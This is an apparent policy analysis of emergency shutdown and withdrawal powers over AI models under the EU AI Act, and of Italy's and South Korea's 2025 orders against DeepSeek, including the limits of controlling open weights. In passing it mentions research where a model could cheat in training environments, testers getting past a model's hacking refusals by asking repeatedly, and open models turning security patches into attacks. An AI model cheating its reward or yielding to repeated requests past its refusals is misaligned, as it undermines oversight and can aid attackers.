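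For the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the Article 2(8) exclusion no longer applied if OpenAI was already offering the model in Europe by then. But if the power had been in force, withdrawing Sol would have cut off European customers while OpenAI continued testing it in the United States. To change how OpenAI ran its tests, the Commission would have needed to evaluate Sol and request measures to reduce the risk.

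Article 2(6) goes further and excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion still applies after the developer starts using them. The Act doesn't define scientific research, though its preamble contrasts it with research aimed at a product.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) looks to the EU's rules on chemicals for a way to separate scientific research from product research. Those rules treat research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up a production process counts as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but work on making chips run more efficiently for the next training run would not. Anthropic's experiment with the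 80 environments in which a model could cheat seems to qualify for the exemption.

As Pistillo acknowledges, scale is a doubtful guide to what counts as scientific research, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose alone is not much help either, since a laboratory can use a general discovery in its next product. For an emergency power, the most useful part of the comparison is the controlled conditions. An exemption that depended on containment would cover a sealed experiment and end when the model left containment.

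### Models that only the developer uses

Whether the Act covers internal deployment is disputed because, unlike California's SB 53, it has no clause that expressly includes such use.

The case for a gap starts with Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts one into service, which can include using it in-house. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market, and a developer that keeps a model to itself does not do that in the ordinary sense. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, also exempts a provider's own model from the duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use doesn't affect people's rights.

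Pistillo's answer relies on another sentence in the same recital, under which a model should be treated as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A frontier model needs tools, permissions and other software to write software or run experiments, and adding these turns it into a system. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment EU AI Act* makes the same argument. On this reading, a developer that equips a model this way for its own staff brings the model under the Act.

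The exemption in Recital 97 also does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The strongest internal models are generally trained with well over 10^25 operations, so their developers could not rely on the exemption.

The argument's weak point is that its crucial step relies on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. Article 2(1)(a) does not list putting a *model* into service among the acts that bring a provider under the Act. Pistillo replies that the Act would otherwise have the odd result of covering weak internal systems and leaving out the strongest. That is a good reason to write the law his way but weaker evidence that the legislature did. He also notes that lighter treatment of models might have been deliberate. He considers the question open, and only the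 EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

His reading seems better for a coding agent that a developer's engineers use every day, because that use goes well beyond prototyping. It is harder to apply to IM1, which OpenAI described as a research model. OpenAI could rely on Article 3(63), and the Commission would have to show that the company had also used the model for ordinary work.

Some existing duties apply before release in any case. Article 55 and the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, require developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including its development. Under the code, developers are also expected to report how they use a model to build or evaluate other models. Pistillo treats models that never become products as a separate question, because a duty to manage a future product's risks during development does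 not necessarily cover them.

Even if Pistillo is right, the Commission could stop little. The Act covers a provider's own use "in the Union". If a Californian developer let its engineers in Dublin use an internal agent, the Commission could ask it to withdraw their access, but their colleagues in San Francisco could keep using the agent, much as Anthropic's American staff could under the June order. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems if their output is used in the EU, for example if the developer sends research results to the Dublin office. But the developer could stop sending the results and keep the model running.

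### Military use and older models

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, a limit on the Act's scope listed in Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*. A flagship model does not escape the Act just because a defence ministry is one of its customers, since its use is not exclusively military. The Commission could have that model withdrawn from the general market, but a separate system that the developer had built on it for an army would probably keep running, even if the flaw was in the weights that both shared.

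Models that reached the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies even to xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, whose estimated training computation is about 46 times the threshold for systemic risk.

It is less clear whether the Commission could have Grok-3 withdrawn before then. The transition rule, Article 111(3), gives providers more time to meet their obligations and does not mention the Commission's powers. Since Article 93 does not expressly require a breach before a withdrawal, the Commission could argue that it can already act against a dangerous old model. xAI could reply that withdrawal is a way of enforcing the Act, and that the Commission can't enforce duties that are not yet due. A cautious Commission would probably try to negotiate first.

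The transition may also last longer in practice than the dates suggest. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the guidelines treat a provider's work on a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's life. A provider could therefore apparently keep improving a model released in early 2025 without losing the extra time to comply. Another company that significantly changed the same model after 2 August 2025 would have to comply immediately for its modified version.

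### The stop button in Article 14

Article 14 of the Act, which is often confused with the power in Article 93, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that a person can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 14 lets the people who supervise a system stop that system, but it does not concern the underlying model.

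If a water company used an AI system to control the safety of its pumps, its staff would need to be able to stop the system without causing a flood. Stopping it would not affect anyone else who used the same model. A recall of the model would stop the system from outside the company. Article 93 does not mention a safe state, so the company would still need its own plan for losing the model.

Companies do not have to meet this requirement yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

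Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, national authorities can also restrict, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its provider fails to correct formal faults, such as a missing safety mark or registration. They could use this power against a hiring tool built on a flagship model, but not to withdraw the model itself.

### Results for the eight test systems

The table assumes an American developer that sells its flagship in the EU and launched it after 2 August 2025. "Reached" means the Commission could have the system restricted, withdrawn or recalled within the EU.

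| Test system | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flagship sold as hosted access | Reached | Customers outside the EU can keep using it |
| 2. The same model on a cloud service | Reached indirectly | The developer is normally the provider and has to make the host comply |
| 3. Stronger unreleased internal model | Undecided | Reached on Pistillo's reading, but only for use in the EU |
| 4. Model still in training | Missed | Not yet on the market, though the developer may have to notify the Commission above 10^25 operations |
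| 5. Model under test on outside systems | Missed if unreleased | Article 2(8) excludes the test unless it counts as real-world testing; withdrawing a released model would not stop tests abroad |
| 6. Customer's derivative | Partly reached | Reached on the developer's machines; elsewhere it depends on the contract, unless the customer has become a provider. A separate distilled model is reached if it is general-purpose and on the EU market |
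| 7. Open-weight copies | Missed | The developer can take down its download page but cannot disable copies |
| 8. Older or rival model | Rival reached; older model undecided | Article 93 requires no incident, but providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |

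## Orders against DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea, and the limits of control over open weights

In early 2025 the data-protection authorities of Italy and South Korea took urgent action against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model people could use as a chatbot or download as weights. Both regulators acted over privacy rather than safety, and neither based its action on R1's capabilities. Their measures affected only the service that DeepSeek ran itself, not the copies of the model that other people already held.

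### Italy's order of 30 January 2025

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted within two days. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, for what purposes, and whether they stored it on servers in China, according to the Garante's *IA* (2025). The companies replied that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that EU data-protection law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient in its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

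The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered both companies to limit "definitively" their processing of the personal data of people in Italy within the DeepSeek service. It took effect on receipt. Among other breaches, the regulator found that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data, that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and that the companies had no representative in the EU. Ignoring the order could bring fines and a criminal penalty.

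A chatbot can hardly serve anyone without processing an account name, an internet address or the text of a question, so the order effectively banned DeepSeek from serving people in Italy. Because the order named a service, it applied to any model DeepSeek offered through that service, including later ones, and avoided the trouble other drafters have had defining a covered model.

On 30 January, before the order arrived, the Garante could no longer find the app in Apple's or Google's store, but the website still worked. DeepSeek had restricted new registrations, which it blamed on large-scale attacks, while registered users could log in normally. The order therefore extended the restrictions to the website and existing accounts, but this depended on compliance by DeepSeek, which had just denied being subject to the law. The order had no end date, and the regulator reserved further measures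 until it finished its investigation.

### South Korea's suspension and the return of the app

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The commission then recommended a suspension, and the company agreed. New downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025).

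The pause on downloads did not stop people who had already installed the app from using it, and the website remained open to everybody. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) cites an estimate that about 1.2 million South Korean smartphone users were using DeepSeek in late January. The commission could only advise existing users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information.

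Nam Seok, who directed the commission's investigations, said that DeepSeek had "no appropriate measures" for people who already had the app and that the nature of the internet made blocking difficult, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The first claim is hard to accept, because every question typed into the app went to DeepSeek's servers, and the company could have refused requests from South Korean addresses that same evening. Some users would have avoided the block with a virtual private network, which can hide a person's location, as GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* points out, but most would probably not have bothered. Existing users kept their access because the measure stopped only new downloads, not because the model's weights were public.

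An app-store block is a weak tool against a hosted model. It stops people from installing the app but leaves the servers running. South Korean agencies and companies that blocked DeepSeek on their own networks went further, because they could block the website as well as the app.

In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' questions, without their consent, to Volcano, a subsidiary of the Chinese company ByteDance. It recommended that DeepSeek have that data deleted at once. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that accepting such recommendations within ten days has the same effect as receiving a correction order.

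The app returned on 28 April, after 72 days, as Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reported. By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or their questions used for training. The commission had not yet verified that the data already sent to Volcano had been deleted, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

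### Why the copies were out of reach

Both regulators acted on the flow of data between users and DeepSeek. No data passes between them when someone downloads the weights and runs them on a private computer. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm note from January, pointed out that some versions of the model could run locally without storing anything on a cloud that DeepSeek controlled. Such a copy largely resolves a privacy regulator's concern. WUR's *DeepSeek*, a support page for students at Wageningen University in the Netherlands, recommends a local copy over the website for this reason. A regulator trying to stop a dangerous ability would instead see the local copy as a gap in its control.

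Other companies could also serve R1 from their own machines. Perplexity, an American AI search company, began doing so on 27 January, the day before the Italian regulator's first letter. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, promised that the model ran only in American and European data centres and that no data went to China, according to Benzinga (2025). Neither the Italian order nor the South Korean suspension bound Perplexity. The Garante could have opened a separate case against Perplexity, but it would have had to establish a breach by that company, and do the same for each further host.

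DeepSeek could not have stopped Perplexity on a regulator's behalf either. Anthropic could get its cloud resellers to revoke Fable 5 in June 2026 because it still controlled the weights and had contracts with the resellers. Anyone who downloads public weights can run the model without an account with the developer or its continuing help. Srinivas advertised Perplexity's version as uncensored, so a host can also remove the developer's restrictions.

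Derivatives are even harder for an order to reach, because anyone can publish one under another name. The Wageningen page describes a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's model that runs on an ordinary computer. That version would have kept working even if DeepSeek had switched off all its servers.

The South Korean commission could in principle have gone further and ordered DeepSeek to delete R1. It had required the deletion of a model in an earlier case, on the grounds that the payment company Kakao Pay had unlawfully sent data to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Deletion works while one company holds all the copies, but an order against DeepSeek would have removed only DeepSeek's copies of R1.

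No one could have checked how many copies remained, either. A model-sharing site can count downloads, but not how often people passed a file on or how many copies are running. The commission did not even have a figure for the app's users.

### Who else an order could address

A government that wanted to limit an open-weight model for safety reasons could write to companies other than the developer.

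An order against open weights would most obviously start with model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get them. Taking down a model's page would close the easiest way to obtain it, and would help most in the first hours after publication. Later, anyone with a copy can upload it again, perhaps to a site in another country. A site can automatically recognise an identical file, but further training changes the weights, so the site would need another way to find modified versions.

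Cloud hosts are a better target, because large models need a lot of memory. The full R1 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. Few people have that much memory at home, so most rely on a company that hosts the model, and that company can switch it off as easily as Anthropic could switch off Fable 5. But the government needs to reach every host, including those abroad. A customer can also rent bare machines and load the weights herself, and then the cloud company may not know which model is running.

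Control through hosts also weakens over time, because the models people can run on their own hardware improve. An August 2025 study found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less. The study is listed in *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

An order to the operators of large computing clusters makes sense where the danger comes from scale, as when one customer runs thousands of agents at once. The operator can see that a customer is using many chips without reading the model's output. However, a serious attack may not need many chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at about $1,000 each, which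 is too little for a cluster operator to notice.

The developer is still the right target for an order covering the next version. Until the developer publishes that version, it may hold the only copies, so an order not to publish can be as effective as an order against a closed model. The Italian and South Korean measures did not prohibit publication. DeepSeek published an updated R1 in May 2025, a month after its app returned to South Korea, and Epoch AI classes that version as open weights without restrictions on use. An order against publication would have to be enforceable where the developer is, and it would not stop people from improving the version already published.

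The definitions in existing laws might not cover such a model anyway. Epoch AI estimates the training computation of several leading open models:

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

All three fall below the European Union's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations and the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100 chip, the computing would have cost about $6 million to $8 million, below the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. These models would therefore fall outside the American definitions even if their developers kept the weights private. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market could apply, because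 it starts at about 10^23 operations.

### How long a shutdown keeps an ability scarce

If a government shuts down a closed flagship model everywhere and no other closed model can do the same things, those abilities stay scarce until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The comparison is lenient, because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of simulated repetitions of the scoring. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

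The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

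Despite that fall, the gap may not be closing. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag in general rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 study to four in May 2026. In October 2026, it put the best open model six to seven months behind on its own index of cyber ability.

The effect of a shutdown order also depends on how soon it comes. If L is the lag and t is the time since the closed model's release, both in months, the order preserves about L − t months of scarcity. With a four-month lag, an order three days after release, like the one against Fable 5, preserves nearly all of that time, while an order in the fourth month preserves almost none. The time helps only if defenders use it, for example to repair the software that the model can attack.

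These averages do not show how long a particular ability will stay scarce. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding, so the shutdown did not keep that ability scarce. Open models may take much longer to match other abilities. AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. It also does not treat its result as a forecast of when open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

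The tests may overstate how capable open models are. Epoch reports evidence that open models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, but adds that poor service from third-party hosts may inflate the gap on private benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, also notes that standard tests run models in simple software, without the coding tools they were trained with.

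A shutdown could also lengthen the lag, because developers who distil the closed model would get no new answers from it. None of these estimates measures this effect, which would be small if the developers had already collected enough answers or if another closed model of similar quality stayed available.

### Whether open models belong outside shutdown duties

The practical argument for leaving published weights out of shutdown orders is that a duty to recall them would amount to a ban on publishing them. This argument led California to limit SB 1047's shutdown duty to models a developer controls.

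Open weights also have benefits that a shutdown duty would put at risk. AISI lists private use, adaptation to particular tasks, safety research that needs access to the weights, and a model that no provider can change or withdraw. The last benefit matters in an emergency because a water company that schedules its pumps with its own copy of an open model can keep doing so when a government shuts down a flagship model.

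Hugging Face had a similar experience in July 2026, when it used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

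The institute's tests support Papadatos's point about safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A developer can monitor customers of a hosted model and ban those who misuse it, but it can't do either to someone running a private copy. The open models were also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro.

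Delangue's argument is strong for models whose abilities are already common, where a shutdown duty would do little except discourage publication. Papadatos has the better argument for a model that is well ahead of other open models at something dangerous. The remedy there is testing before release, because a shutdown duty comes too late.

An exemption for open-weight models should also not cover everyone who runs one. A company that serves R1 to paying customers from its own machines can stop it within minutes, and there seems to be no good reason to excuse it from a duty that would bind the host of a closed model. Drafters could exempt the developer for copies it does not control while still binding each large host for the copies it runs. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models has so far apparently left out open models, so it does neither.

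### Results for the eight test systems

R1 is the flagship model in the table, which shows what each measure stopped, although neither regulator was trying to make the model's abilities unavailable.

| Test system | Italy, January 2025 | South Korea, February to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Flagship sold as hosted access | Reached on paper for people in Italy; the website still worked on the day of the order | Partly reached: new app downloads only |
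| 2. The same model on a cloud service | Missed: the order bound only DeepSeek's two companies | Missed |
| 3. Stronger unreleased internal model | Missed | Missed |
| 4. Model still in training | Missed, though the order probably barred training on data that the service collected from people in Italy | Missed; users could later keep their questions out of training |
| 5. Model under test on outside systems | Missed | Missed |
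| 6. Customer's derivative | Missed | Missed |
| 7. Open-weight copies | Missed | Missed |
| 8. Older or rival model | Rivals missed; DeepSeek's older models reached on paper if it offered them through the same service | Missed |
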